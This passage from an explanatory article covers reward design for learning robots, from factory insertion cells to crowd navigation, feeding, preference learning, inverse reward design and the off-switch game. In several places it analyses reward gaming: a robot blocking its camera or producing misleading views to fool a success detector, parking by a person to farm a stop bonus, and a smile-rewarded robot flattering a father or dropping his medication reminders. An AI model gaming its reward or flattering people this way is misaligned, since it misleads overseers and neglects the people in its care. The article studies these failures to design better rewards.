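Here v_h is the person's walking speed, t_r the time the system takes to react, and t_s the time the robot takes to stop. The robot approaches at speed v_r and travels a distance d_s while braking. The margin m allows for an outstretched arm and sensor errors. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s and the robot moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes in 0.3 seconds over 0.15 m. With a margin of 0.3 m, the distance is 0.64 + 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.3 = 1.19 m. If the robot moves at half that speed and brakes with the same strength, the distance falls to about 0.79 m.

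If the work requires contact, the builder can limit force instead. The limits differ between parts of the body, and they are stricter when the robot traps a hand against a table than when it bumps the hand and moves on. An arm that is safe with an empty gripper may be unsafe when it holds a narrow peg, because the peg concentrates the same force on a much smaller patch of skin.

These protections work from the start of training, when the policy is still trying random movements. A penalty for hitting people would teach the robot only after it had hit a real or simulated person. In *Reinforcement learning shows promise for industrial robotics*, Siemens engineers Solowjow and Aparicio (2018) recommended a similar division of labour for protecting parts, in which conventional control enforces the constraints and filters the learned commands while learning deals with friction and contact.

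The reward can even conflict with safety protections. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes robots that soldered cables on a working electric-motor line, in an unfenced space shared with workers. The robots learned from human examples and corrections, and their measured production time included pauses for safety. A robot rewarded for each finished motor would lose reward during every pause, so its policy should have no control over when the pauses happen.

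### Why are many factory rewards harder to write?

A success detector can be wrong. The memory card classifier was 97% accurate on its test images. Suppose the peg cell's detector runs ten times a second and wrongly reports success for 3% of views of an unseated peg. If the errors were independent, a failed ten-second attempt would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of being rewarded at least once.

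Requiring five positive views in a row would remove nearly all such random errors. But real errors tend to come from particular views, such as one in which the gripper hides the gap beneath the peg. An arm can learn to produce that view, much as the grasping robot of 2017 learned to block its camera. Luo and colleagues collected extra examples when their classifiers made mistakes. They could also confirm success without a classifier, because the computer started up after the robot had assembled its parts. Detectors can also miss tasks the robot has completed, which was one of the main problems on the motor line.

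Many industrial tasks also have no clear line between success and failure. For their master's thesis at Aalborg University, *Robot Learning From a Human Expert Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Andersen, Hansen and Madsen (2019) asked six people with relevant expertise to rate 15 possible uses of reinforcement learning inspired by four Danish organisations. The panel scored the difficulty of each reward from 1 (simple) to 5 (not achievable).

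| Task | Difficulty of the reward |
|---|---|
| Planning a painting arm's movements | 1 in all three cases |
| Deciding how to paint a part | 3 for a known beam or window frame, 4 for an unknown part |
| Hanging meat on hooks | 3 for one fixed hook, 4 for several hooks or a loose rack |
| Powder-coating a window frame from start to finish | 4 in all three cases |
| Moving a patient's leg | 2 if unconscious, 4 if conscious but paralysed, 5 if the patient moves too |

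Eight of the 15 rewards scored 4 or 5. Only simulation did worse, with nine scores in that range. These were quick opinions about imagined projects, and robot learning has advanced a great deal since 2019, so the scores don't show what is possible today, but the pattern is still informative. In the last row, the leg and the robot stay the same, but the reward gets harder to design as the patient becomes more involved. In the hardest case, the reward would have to separate the robot's movements from the patient's.

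A reward that counts parts also doesn't measure how the cell affects the people who work beside it. Going from 8.3 to 4.8 seconds per insertion raises the maximum output from about 430 to 750 an hour. If a worker loaded the parts by hand, she would have to work about 70% faster to keep up, but the reward would only go up. It would also miss benefits such as relief from heavy lifting in the meat-hanging example, where people now lift pieces so heavy that they aren't allowed to do it for long.

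The reward can reasonably leave out the worker's strain as long as a manager actually sets the line to a pace that suits her. If the company lets the learning system control the line's speed as well, the reward has to cover her workload.

### Removing the conditions one at a time

If the arm paints the block instead of inserting a peg, success is a matter of degree, and the reward has to balance an even coat against wasted paint and time. Sometimes an industry has already defined what counts as acceptable work. *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) matches the final reward for installing a prefabricated window to the criteria for accepting the work. Without such criteria, the designers have to choose weights or ask people to judge the results.

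Now suppose the peg stays the same but some blocks arrive with a blocked hole. Under the original reward, an attempt with a 1% chance of success earns 0.01 on average, while stopping to call a worker earns 0, so the arm will try to force the peg in. If every failed attempt breaks the block and loses 5 points, an attempt with success probability p is worth p − 5(1 − p) on average. The arm should then try only if p is above 5/6, or about 83%. This requires a penalty for damage in the reward and a good estimate of p.

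Without limits on reach and force, the arm could slam the peg into the hole or knock over a rack of parts on the way, and still receive a reward of 1. The reward function would need to account for excessive force and for damage to anything within reach that someone might care about. Zhang and colleagues' penalty for high torque would help only a little, because it is the same whether the arm pushes against a bolt or a hand.

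If the builders remove the fence and the sensors that detect people, the reward function has to account for injuries. It also has to account for smaller matters that no safety standard settles, such as whether the arm startles a worker or keeps her waiting. Some of these depend on what she wants, which the cell's cameras can't measure the way they measure a peg.

Finally, suppose the block is an engine casing worth thousands of pounds. The reward function can no longer give 0 to both a harmless miss and a cracked casing. A penalty for cracks would rank them below harmless misses, but the arm might have to crack several casings to learn from it. Solowjow and Aparicio's robot learned an insertion in fewer than seven attempts, and they still warned that each attempt could damage the part. The arm would have to practise on scrap metal or in simulation first.

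Carrying tea through someone's living room removes all five conditions at once.

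## What must a reward cover when a robot works among people?

The reward for a robot in a home, on a hospital ward or on a pavement has to cover most of what the builders of a factory cell deal with in advance.

| In the cell | Among people | What the reward has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Success is measurable | A patient may finish a meal and have hated every spoonful | Terms for comfort, based on measurable stand-ins |
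| Situations are few and known | Pedestrians push prams, look at phones and change direction | Terms that apply to anyone anywhere, such as distance |
| Reach, speed and force have limits | A feeding robot has to put a spoon in someone's mouth | Penalties for force that depend on where the robot touches |
| Fences or sensors protect people | People surround the robot and are often its task | Penalties for collisions, crowding and delay |
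| Failures are cheap | A robot can't practise by bumping into patients | Terms that a simulator can compute for simulated people |

Some of these conditions can survive outside the factory. For example, a delivery robot can be light and slow, which leaves less for the reward to prevent. But developers do most of the early training in simulation, where the robot meets only the kinds of people someone has programmed. *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation* (2024) added pedestrians who deviate from the usual model, a way for the policy to estimate how unpredictable each pedestrian is, and a reward for responding well to them. Collisions fell by 82% compared with the original policy. The three changes were made together, so the result doesn't show how much the reward contributed.

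### A reward for moving through a crowd

Rewards for robots in crowds tend to share the same few terms. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey, lists a reward for arriving, smaller rewards for progress, and penalties for collisions, for coming uncomfortably close to someone and for breaking social norms. Many designers also penalise jerky movement. Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, use a compact version for a wheeled robot:

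$$R=R_{\text{base}}+0.03\,R_{\text{prog}}+0.0075\,R_{\text{rot}}$$

The second term rewards getting closer to the goal, and the third penalises fast turning. The base reward is

$$R_{\text{base}}=\begin{cases}-0.5 & \text{if the robot hits a person}\\ -0.05 & \text{if it hits an obstacle}\\ -0.125\,(0.2-d) & \text{if } 0<d<0.2\\ 1 & \text{if it reaches the goal}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

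where d is the gap in metres between the robot and the nearest person, and each step lasts a quarter of a second. Hitting a person costs ten times as much as hitting a wall. Staying 10 cm from someone costs 0.05 per second, so ten seconds of it costs as much as a collision.

The break-even test that Knox and colleagues applied to driving rewards shows that a robot that hits someone on three trips out of five would score higher here than one that never sets out. If a collision ends the run, and we ignore discounting and the two small terms, a robot that reaches its goal with probability p and otherwise hits someone earns p − 0.5(1 − p) on average. This is positive whenever p is above 1/3, while a robot that never sets out earns zero.

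The trained robot behaved far better than that. In the first set of simulated tests, the main version hit nobody, reached its goal in 94.2% of runs and stayed more than half a metre from everyone for about 90% of the way. Going round people was easy, so even a weak penalty was enough, and the simulated people also avoided the robot. The weights would matter more where avoiding people is harder, for instance in a hospital corridor half blocked by a bed.

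Larger penalties don't necessarily put safety first. *Towards Adaptive Interaction Strategies for Human Companion Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises a collision by 200 and gives at most 50 for keeping the right distance from the robot's companion, and claims that this gives safety strict priority. But rewards add up, so if the robot can earn 50 at every step, five such steps outweigh a collision.

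### Rewarding a robot for giving way

Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, wrote a more detailed reward, which includes these terms:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Each step (0.15 s) | −0.02, offset by up to 0.02 for speed |
| Change in turning speed | −0.5 per rad/s |
| Being within 0.5 m of a person | Up to −0.15, or −0.3 at full speed |
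| Stopping when someone is within 1.5 m in front | Up to +0.1 per step, more the closer they are |
| Driving on in that situation | A penalty that grows with speed and closeness |
| Hitting someone it should have stopped for | −50 |
| Hitting an obstacle | −30 |
| Running out of time | −9 |
| Any other contact with a person | −3.5 |

The reward penalises a collision according to who is at fault. If someone walks into a stationary robot, the robot loses only 3.5 points, because it could hardly have prevented the contact. That seems fair on a wide pavement, but a robot that stops in a dark hallway where the father will trip over it also loses only 3.5 points, even though he would blame the robot.

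The term for stopping also leaves a loophole. Suppose the robot parks facing someone standing still 0.6 m away. It earns 0.06 per step for stopping and loses 0.02 for time, a net gain of 0.04. Over the maximum 500 steps, that comes to 20 points, or 11 after the penalty for running out of time. Whether training would find this behaviour depends on the discount factor and the bonus for reaching the goal. Keeping the penalty for driving on but dropping the bonus for stopping would close the loophole.

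### Personal space

The anthropologist Edward Hall divided the space around a person into intimate, personal, social and public zones. Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026), in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, turned these zones into a cost that is highest close to a person and fades with distance. At each step, the robot computes an average cost C for its surroundings, between 0 and 1, and receives

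$$r_t=-15\,(C_t-C_{t-1})$$

The robot loses points as it moves into someone's space and gains points as it leaves. This resembles potential-based shaping and has the same side effect. Without discounting, a robot that passes close to someone regains all the points it lost once it is clear of them. Soualhi and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99 per step. If C rises by 0.2, the robot loses 3 points, and if it leaves ten steps later, it regains about 2.7. The net penalty for the intrusion is about 0.3 points, compared with a reward of 10 points for reaching the goal.

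The shaping term still changed what the robots learned. In simulations with 15 people crossing a circle, the average closest distance between a person and a robot trained with one learning method rose from 0.48 to 0.65 m, and the share of time the robot spent within 0.25 m of someone fell from 3.8% to 1.4%. Its success rate rose from 83% to 87%, and its trips took about half a second longer. The term probably helped mainly by giving the learner earlier feedback.

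These closeness figures cover only successful runs. Even with the new term, the robot hit someone in 12% of runs in the circle and 23% in a corridor. When Soualhi and colleagues made the term's weight too large, the robot avoided gaps it could have passed through, and its success rate fell. They have not yet asked people how the behaviour feels.

### Freezing in place and forcing people aside

A robot that avoids every gap may end up not moving at all. *Frozone* (2020) describes this "freezing robot problem", in which a robot facing pedestrians halts or oscillates indefinitely. One of the planners that Van Der Meer and colleagues tested for comparison kept its distance better than any other method, staying more than half a metre from people for 93.5% of the way, but it ran out of time in 18.5% of runs. When its predictions of where people would go became too uncertain, every path it considered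 looked likely to cause a collision. A reward based only on distance and collisions would not penalise a robot for freezing in a ward doorway while a nurse waited behind it with a trolley.

A robot can also fail by continuing on its path and relying on people to move. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) trained one policy among simulated people who avoided the robot and another among people who ignored it. Among people who ignored the robot, the first policy succeeded in about 50% of runs and the second in about 97%. The first policy had learned to rely on people avoiding the robot. A collision penalty doesn't discourage this reliance, because a person who jumps aside prevents the collision.

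Van Der Meer et al. and Vaglio et al. therefore also trained their robots among people who couldn't see them. Another option is to penalise the disturbance itself. *Evaluating Robot Influence on Pedestrian Behavior Models for Crowd Simulation and Benchmarking* (2024) gave a robot the task of reaching its goal while changing pedestrians' speed and path as little as possible. *SINRL* (2025) penalises the robot for each simulated person near it. The penalty grows with the difference between the person's speed and the robot's, and is higher if the robot enters their personal space.

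Sometimes a robot does need to ask people to move. Nishimura and Yonetani (2020), in *L2B*, let a robot beep to clear its path and gave it two penalties:

$$R_s=\begin{cases}\beta\,(d-r_b) & \text{if it beeps and } d<r_b\\ \eta\,(d-d_c) & \text{otherwise, if } d<d_c\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here d is the distance to the nearest person, r_b is the range within which people react to a beep, and d_c is the distance below which they feel crowded. Both penalties grow as the robot gets closer, and η is larger than β, so crowding someone weighs more heavily than beeping. But only one penalty applies at a time, so a robot that beeps at someone very close avoids the penalty for crowding them.

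With 20 simulated pedestrians, the beeping robot succeeded in 91% of runs and never ran out of time, while an earlier method without the beep succeeded in 70%. With 10 or 15 pedestrians, the beeping robot collided nearly twice as often as the earlier method. The simulation based people's reactions to a beep on how people flee a threat, and it did not measure how annoying the beeps were. In a hospital at night, the annoyance could matter more than a few seconds' delay.

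### Feeding and dressing

A robot that feeds or dresses someone can't treat contact as failure. Assistive Gym, a simulator that Zackory Erickson and colleagues released in 2020, therefore combines a reward for the task with a weighted list of costs:

$$r=r_{\text{task}}-\sum_i w_i\,C_i$$

The costs cover fast arm movements, force on the wrong part of the body, high force on the right part, spilt food, food that enters the mouth too quickly, and the force of a garment on the body. A designer chooses the weights w_i to represent what a person would mind most.

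The shape of each penalty function matters as much as its weight. If the penalty is proportional to force and adds up over time, a sleeve resting on an arm with 1 newton of force for 50 seconds is penalized the same as a spoon pressing on a gum with 50 newtons for one second. Squaring the force makes the spoon's penalty 50 times the sleeve's. The right penalty also depends on the person, who may have a sore shoulder or thin skin, and on whether they expected the touch.

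Outside simulation, a robot may have only a wrist force sensor, which can detect that a sleeve has snagged but not whether it has caught on a thumb or a button. The reward also has to cover more than force, such as whether the robot waits for the person to finish a sentence before offering the next spoonful.

### What people report

People's ratings don't always follow the quantities that these rewards measure. *Look Further* (2026) tested a delivery robot in residential buildings with 42 participants. In head-on encounters, they rated a behaviour that relied on detecting people from farther away as safer (5.15 out of 7) and smoother (5.49) than the others. One participant liked that the robot moved off and left more space. But the behaviour didn't help people walk any faster, so a reward based on pedestrians' delay would not have reflected the improvement.

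People also differ in how comfortable they feel around a robot. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026), 32 volunteers walked towards a robot in a hallway 3.2 metres wide. They believed the robot was autonomous, although a person was driving it. Their average comfort did not rise over five trials, and the differences between people persisted. *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), which probably describes the same 32 people, reports that comfort ratings varied more when the robot moved slowly. Home robots usually move slowly, so a single comfort weight may suit them least.

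Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics vs Surveys*, compared people's ratings with formulas. They recorded 24 runs of a real robot among people and showed animations of the runs to 70 participants, who rated how unobtrusive, friendly, smooth and far-sighted the robot was. The researchers then sorted the runs into two groups twice, once by these ratings and once by eleven common measurements, such as distance, speed and time to goal. The agreement between the two groupings was −0.04, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 a perfect match.

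The best subset of measurements scored 0.54. It included the robot's speed, its distance from people and the time it spent in their intimate and personal space. But it was the best of 2,047 combinations tried on only 24 runs, so it might do worse on new runs. Smoothness was especially hard to capture. The researchers had expected the total amount of turning to reflect it, but that didn't correlate reliably with people's ratings. The ratings also came from people watching animations, which differs from having a robot come up behind them.

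Expert judgement may sometimes tune a robot better than a formula does. In a blind test with ten groups, *Learning to Tune Like an Expert* (2025) found that, on all five questions, people preferred a robot whose settings came from expert examples to one tuned by reinforcement learning. The expert-tuned robot's users and the pedestrians around it differed over whether its route matched their expectations, perhaps because the experts had mostly considered the users.

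### Kingsford's Social Reward Function

If formulas for distance and smoothness miss how people feel, a robot could take its reward from their reactions instead. *A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics* (Kingsford, 2022) describes three options for social robots. Engineers can design each interaction by hand. A robot can learn social behaviour as a by-product of working with people, but it must then learn both what humans evolved over generations and what a child learns. Or designers can build the social cues that humans are born with into the reward and let the robot learn the rest.

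Kingsford prefers the third option. He looks at what infants can do and what people share across cultures to find cues that are probably innate. His list includes detecting faces and eyes, recognising some facial expressions, mimicking others' movements, noticing how living things move and hearing emotion in a voice. The reward uses simple facial expressions, emotion in the voice and the presence of a person. He considers touch a good sign too, but leaves it out because a robot's shape might invite touching regardless of how it behaves.

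The emotional part of the reward is

$$r=k_F\,\mathbf{w}_F\cdot\mathbf{x}_F+k_S\,\mathbf{w}_S\cdot\mathbf{x}_S$$

The list x_F contains a score for each emotion a program detects in the face, and x_S does the same for speech. The weights w_F and w_S set how good or bad each emotion is, and k_F and k_S set how much the face and speech count. So a designer still has to decide, for example, how much worse anger is than sadness.

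The face program identified the right emotion in 69% of test images. The three speech programs were right about a third of the time, although the paper's appendix lists 16% for one of them. To test the whole function, Kingsford collected 437 ten-second clips from YouTube, using search terms such as "interview", "crying" and "senate hearing". Each clip had a human label, from −2 to 2, for how much a robot should be rewarded for causing that scene. The function's scores correlated with these labels at 0.491. Using faces alone gave 0.486, so the speech programs added almost nothing.

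This is a moderate correlation. On average, the function scored neutral clips at −0.087, below the slightly negative ones at −0.033. It often misclassified intensity as anger or fear, for instance when a comedian spoke aggressively. A home robot with this reward might learn to switch off the television when the father shouts happily while watching a football match.

Kingsford couldn't run an experiment with a robot because of COVID restrictions, and found no suitable recordings of people with robots. The clips therefore test whether the function can recognise a good scene, but not what a robot would do to produce one.

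### Earlier and later uses of human reactions

In an older approach, described in MIT Media Lab's *Robot Learning from Human-Generated Rewards*, a live trainer signals approval or disapproval, and the learning algorithm treats these signals as numerical rewards. This may take less skill and effort than demonstrating the task. The best-known example is TAMER, which Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009. It learns to predict the trainer's feedback on each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer has already considered an action's consequences when judging it, so TAMER doesn't add up future approval. It therefore has less incentive than an ordinary reinforcement learner to set up situations that will earn praise later.

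EMPATHIC, by Yuchen Cui, Knox and colleagues (2020), used reactions that people didn't give deliberately. Participants watched a simulated taxi whose success affected their pay, and a program learned to infer from their faces and head movements which events were good or bad. The researchers then tested the same mapping on a robot's sorting task. A frown in this work was evidence about the task's reward, whereas in Kingsford's function the frown itself lowers the reward, so a robot can increase its reward by preventing frowns by any means.

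Later work has tried signals that are harder to fake. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) used decoded neural responses to reward a simulated arm for moving objects around obstacles. The arm learned much better than with a sparse reward and about as well as with a dense, hand-written one. Using brain signals helps when nobody can write the reward, but they can't show whether a person is right to be pleased with what the robot did.

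### Would a robot rewarded for smiles treat people well?

Such a robot could raise its score by being kind, but also by flattering the father, as chatbots selected for pleasing users tend to do. It could also keep him talking past his bedtime, because Kingsford's function rewards company as well. It might stop reminding him about his tablets if he scowls at each reminder, even though good care can be unpleasant. A nurse who changes a painful dressing, for example, causes more grimaces than one who leaves it dirty.

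Facial expressions are also an inconsistent guide to what people feel. A 2019 research review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded that how people express emotions varies substantially across cultures, situations and individuals. Parkinson's disease can leave a person's face almost still, whatever they feel. A lack of reaction doesn't necessarily mean agreement either, since the person may be asleep or may have given up complaining.

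Kingsford anticipates the objection about unpleasantness, arguing that bad feelings are useful only when they lead to better ones later, and that a robot that maximises the sum of future rewards should still accept the useful ones. Suppose a walking exercise lowers the father's score by 0.3 per second for ten minutes, a loss of 180 points, and then raises it by 0.01 per second for the next 16 hours, a gain of 576. Without discounting, the exercise gains 396 points overall, so the robot would favour it. With a discount factor of 0.99 per second, however, the rewards after the exercise count for at most about 0.2% of their value, and the robot would let him stay in his chair.

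Even without discounting, the robot has to discover that the father is cheerful at nine in the evening because he walked at ten in the morning. Kingsford leaves open how far a robot can learn such connections by itself. His reply also assumes that everything good for the father eventually shows in his mood. But the father may want an honest answer about his health even if it never makes him happier.

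Kingsford says a robot might learn to game its reward, for example by provoking nervous laughter or constant surprise. He suggests collecting more data and training adversarial agents to search for behaviour that scores well but that human judges dislike. This should catch mistakes that judges can see, but it will be less useful against flattery, because the judges may enjoy it too.

A narrower use of reactions seems easier to defend. Designers could count a wince against a movement without rewarding the robot for smiles. If the father winces as the spoon touches his gum, the robot learns at once about something its force sensor may have missed, and it has little to gain by misleading him. The robot could also learn each person's usual expressions, which would help with the man whose face hardly moves.

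A long trial in real homes could show whether the broader idea works. Some robots would learn from reactions and others from outcomes the household chose, and researchers would track things that neither reward measures, such as whether people still wanted the robot after several months. Kingsford's reply would fail if people smiled more but became weaker or more isolated, and it would gain support if their health and friendships also improved, even in homes where the robot had to do unpleasant things. Kingsford would prefer not to tell participants that the robot is watching their reactions, because people who know may change their expressions. In a home, that would mean filming the father and his guests without their knowledge.

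## Can a robot infer the reward from what people do and say?

People who can't say how many points a robot should lose for a spill can often show it how to carry a cup, or say which of two deliveries they liked better. Programs can infer a reward function from such evidence, as EMPATHIC did from people's faces. Every such program needs a model of how people's preferences affect their actions. If that model is wrong, the program can infer a bad reward function even from good evidence.

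### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a high return under a given reward function. The observed behaviour usually comes from demonstrations, such as recordings of a person guiding the robot's arm. The designers also list features, which are measurable things that the reward might depend on, such as the seconds taken and the number of spills.

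The program then needs a model of how people choose. Most models treat people as noisily rational, so they tend to pick trajectories with high returns but sometimes pick worse ones. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, write the standard form as

$$P(\tau\mid\theta,\beta)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,\theta\cdot\phi(\tau)\big)$$

Here φ(τ) is the sum of the features along trajectory τ and θ contains their weights, so θ·φ(τ) is the trajectory's return. The number β measures how consistently the person picks good trajectories. When β is 0 they choose at random, and when it is very high they almost always choose the best one. The program searches for the weights that make the recorded demonstrations most probable.

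Suppose the quick way past the vase on the hall table takes 40 seconds and the way round takes 42. The designers have set the cost of time at 0.05 per second and want to learn w, the penalty for passing close to the vase. The daughter guides the robot through the hall ten times and goes round the table on nine of them. Going round has a return that is higher by w − 0.1, so the best fit satisfies

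$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(w-0.1)}}=0.9$$

The penalty is about 2.3 with β at 1 and about 0.32 with β at 10. The designers would therefore infer a penalty about seven times as large from the same ten trips if they assumed that the daughter chooses more erratically.

Even if a demonstrator is perfectly consistent, many reward functions fit what they do. A reward function that gives 0 to everything fits any demonstration, because it makes all behaviour equally good. If no cat enters the hall while the daughter is teaching the robot, every penalty for stepping on a cat fits equally well. Demonstrations in a home with a cat could narrow the range of penalties.

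Merker and colleagues study an ambiguity that can remain even when the relevant object is in view. For example, someone might teach a robot to carry coffee across a table, with demonstrations that pass a laptop at varying distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to think about it. The demonstrations look the same either way, and a robot trained with standard methods learns to ignore the laptop.

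### Choosing between two runs

Demonstrations also require someone who can do the task, which rules out the man in the armchair if he can no longer carry a cup. He can still watch two runs and say which he prefers. The usual model of his answer is the Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{G_1}}{e^{G_1}+e^{G_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(G_1-G_2)}}$$

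G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two runs, and the left-hand side is the probability that he prefers run 1. If the returns are 2 and 1, the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. If they are 4 and 2, it rises to 88%. A program adjusts a reward model, often a neural network, to make the answers people gave as probable as possible. Developers also use this method to fine-tune language models.

The formula uses people's inconsistency to estimate how much the runs differ in return. If the man always chose the run with the higher return, his answers would reveal only how he ranks the runs, which isn't enough to determine how bad a crash or a spill is compared with a delay. If he picks the better run 73% of the time in one pairing and 88% in another, the difference in return is probably larger in the second pairing.

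Only the difference between the returns matters, so returns of 12 and 11 give the same 73% as 2 and 1. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, show why this is a problem when runs can differ in length but people compare clips of equal length. Adding a constant to every reward then changes none of the predicted answers, but it can change the best behaviour, as it did when the drink robot gained by staying in the hallway. Researchers often avoid the problem by making every run the same length.

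### Do people judge by reward or by regret?

In practice, people often compare short clips, and programs usually treat the clip they prefer as the one in which the robot collects more reward. Knox and colleagues doubt that this is right. In one clip they describe, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In another, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has lost no reward yet and the second has lost some for the scrape, but most people would probably prefer the second clip.

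Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If chance plays no part, the regret of a clip σ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^{*}(s_{\text{start}})-\Big(\sum_{t} r_t+V^{*}(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

V* is the value of a situation if the robot acts as well as possible from then on. Regret is therefore the return that was available at the start of the clip, minus both the reward collected during the clip and the return still available at the end.

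In one ten-second clip, the drink robot walks towards the armchair, and in another it walks away from it. It loses 0.5 points for time in both, so a model based on reward predicts a 50–50 split. The first clip has no regret, while the second has a regret of 1 because the robot has wasted ten seconds and needs another ten to walk back. If the formula uses regret instead of return, with lower regret preferred, the model predicts that 73% of answers will favour the first clip.

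To find out which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues had participants compare clips of a delivery van on a 10 by 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the total by a dollar or two. Participants learned these amounts and drove the van themselves before making 40 to 50 comparisons each. After removing people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

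The regret model had an average prediction error of 0.57, against 0.62 for the reward model and 0.69 for guessing, so it gave people's actual answers a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the reward model. This small gap affected learning. With about 90 preferences or fewer, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the reward model, and with about 180 or more, both always did. The reward model needed a second round of comparisons, chosen to help it, to reach that level. Without that round, it produced driving worse than random moves.

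The participants already knew what everything was worth in dollars, so the experiment shows how people express a reward they have been taught, but not that comparisons can uncover what a father wants from his robot. The regret model also assumes that people recognise good decisions. Someone who doesn't know that the back corridor is quicker might rate the robot lower for using it.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a program that assumes people judge by reward when they actually judge by regret. The paper treats what the program learns as the optimal advantage, which scores each action by how far it falls short of the best one available. The best action scores 0 and all others score less, much like the labelled steps in Knox's gridworld, and the scores have similar weaknesses. A robot that maximises them can still behave well in the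 same home, but it may go wrong if someone moves the armchair. If the scores are all slightly too high, the robot may get a higher total by never finishing its task.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer who writes a reward function is also giving evidence about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the problem of working back from the written reward to the intended one inverse reward design. Their model assumes that the designer chose weights that work well in the environment she had in mind:

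$$P(\tilde w\mid w^{*},\tilde M)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,w^{*}\cdot\phi(\tau)\,]\big)$$

The written weights are w̃, the intended weights are w*, and M̃ is the environment in which she designed the reward. The average is over the trajectories a robot would take in M̃ if it followed the written weights. β now measures how good she is at designing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer which intended weights would make the written ones a sensible choice.

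In their example, an engineer called Alice designs a reward for a robot that crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. She never thinks of lava, so her reward has no penalty for it. Since her training map has no lava, rewards that penalise it heavily, ignore it or favour it would all produce the same behaviour there. The missing penalty is therefore no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each step, the route across one square of lava takes 6 steps, and the route around it takes 10. The robot considers three equally likely values for lava.

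| Value of a lava square | Route across lava | Way round |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | −56 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| +50 | 44 | −10 |
| Average | −6 | −10 |

A robot that is uncertain about the reward but maximises the average still crosses the lava, just as it would if it took Alice's reward literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot compare the worst case for each route, and it goes round the lava because −10 is better than −56.

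In simulations where 5% of each test map was lava, robots that used inverse reward design drove into it less often than robots that took the reward literally. This held even when the robots had no lava detector and had only 50 noisy measurements of each square. In another test, lava gave the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other. The literal robot could head for such squares, while the robot using inverse reward design went to a target that matched on both sensors. All methods did worse when a program first classified each square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes classified lava as the target.

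The same caution makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold. The method also fails if none of the rewards the robot considers resembles the intended one. No people took part as designers. The model also assumes that designers make random mistakes, but everyone on a team may forget about pets for the same reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important.

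Designers can also write a separate reward for each test environment, and the robot infers from these a single reward that would explain them all. One reward might suit a flat with a narrow hallway and another a house with a dog. Ellis Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan proposed this method, called independent reward design, in 2018. In user studies with a gridworld and a robot arm, people found it faster and easier than writing one reward for every environment, and the results were better. It worked best when each environment involved only part of the problem.

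A robot can also infer what people want from the state of a room, even if nobody has written or demonstrated anything. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues point out that people have usually arranged a room to suit themselves before the robot arrives. Their method infers which rewards would have led a person to leave the room as it is. If careless walkers would break a vase in a busy hallway on one trip in ten, it would have only a 0.5% chance of surviving 50 trips. An intact vase there therefore suggests that people take care around it. The inference is weaker when people can't arrange a room as they would like. Dust on a high shelf may mean that the resident doesn't mind dust, or that they can't reach the shelf.

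### A robot that knows it doesn't know the reward

In the methods described so far, the person provides evidence and the robot interprets it afterwards. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats the two as partners in a game who share a reward function that only the person knows. Fisac, Gates and colleagues explain in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) that this gives the robot a reason to learn from the person's actions, and gives the person a reason to act informatively, because a better-informed robot is more helpful.

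The robot may also have a reason to ask before it acts. Suppose it finds a crumpled note beside the armchair. Throwing it away is worth 1 point if it is rubbish and −2 if the father wanted it, and leaving it is worth 0. If the robot asks, he tells it whether to throw the note away.

| | 80% sure it is rubbish | 99% sure it is rubbish |
|---|---|---|
| Throw it away without asking | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Ask, if he never makes a mistake | 0.80 | 0.99 |
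| Ask, if he is wrong one time in ten | 0.68 | 0.89 |

At 80%, asking is worth twice as much as acting alone, because his answer prevents the bad outcome. The same reasoning applies when he reaches for the off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a robot that is unsure of the reward can do better by letting a person switch it off, since the attempt means its plan was probably bad.

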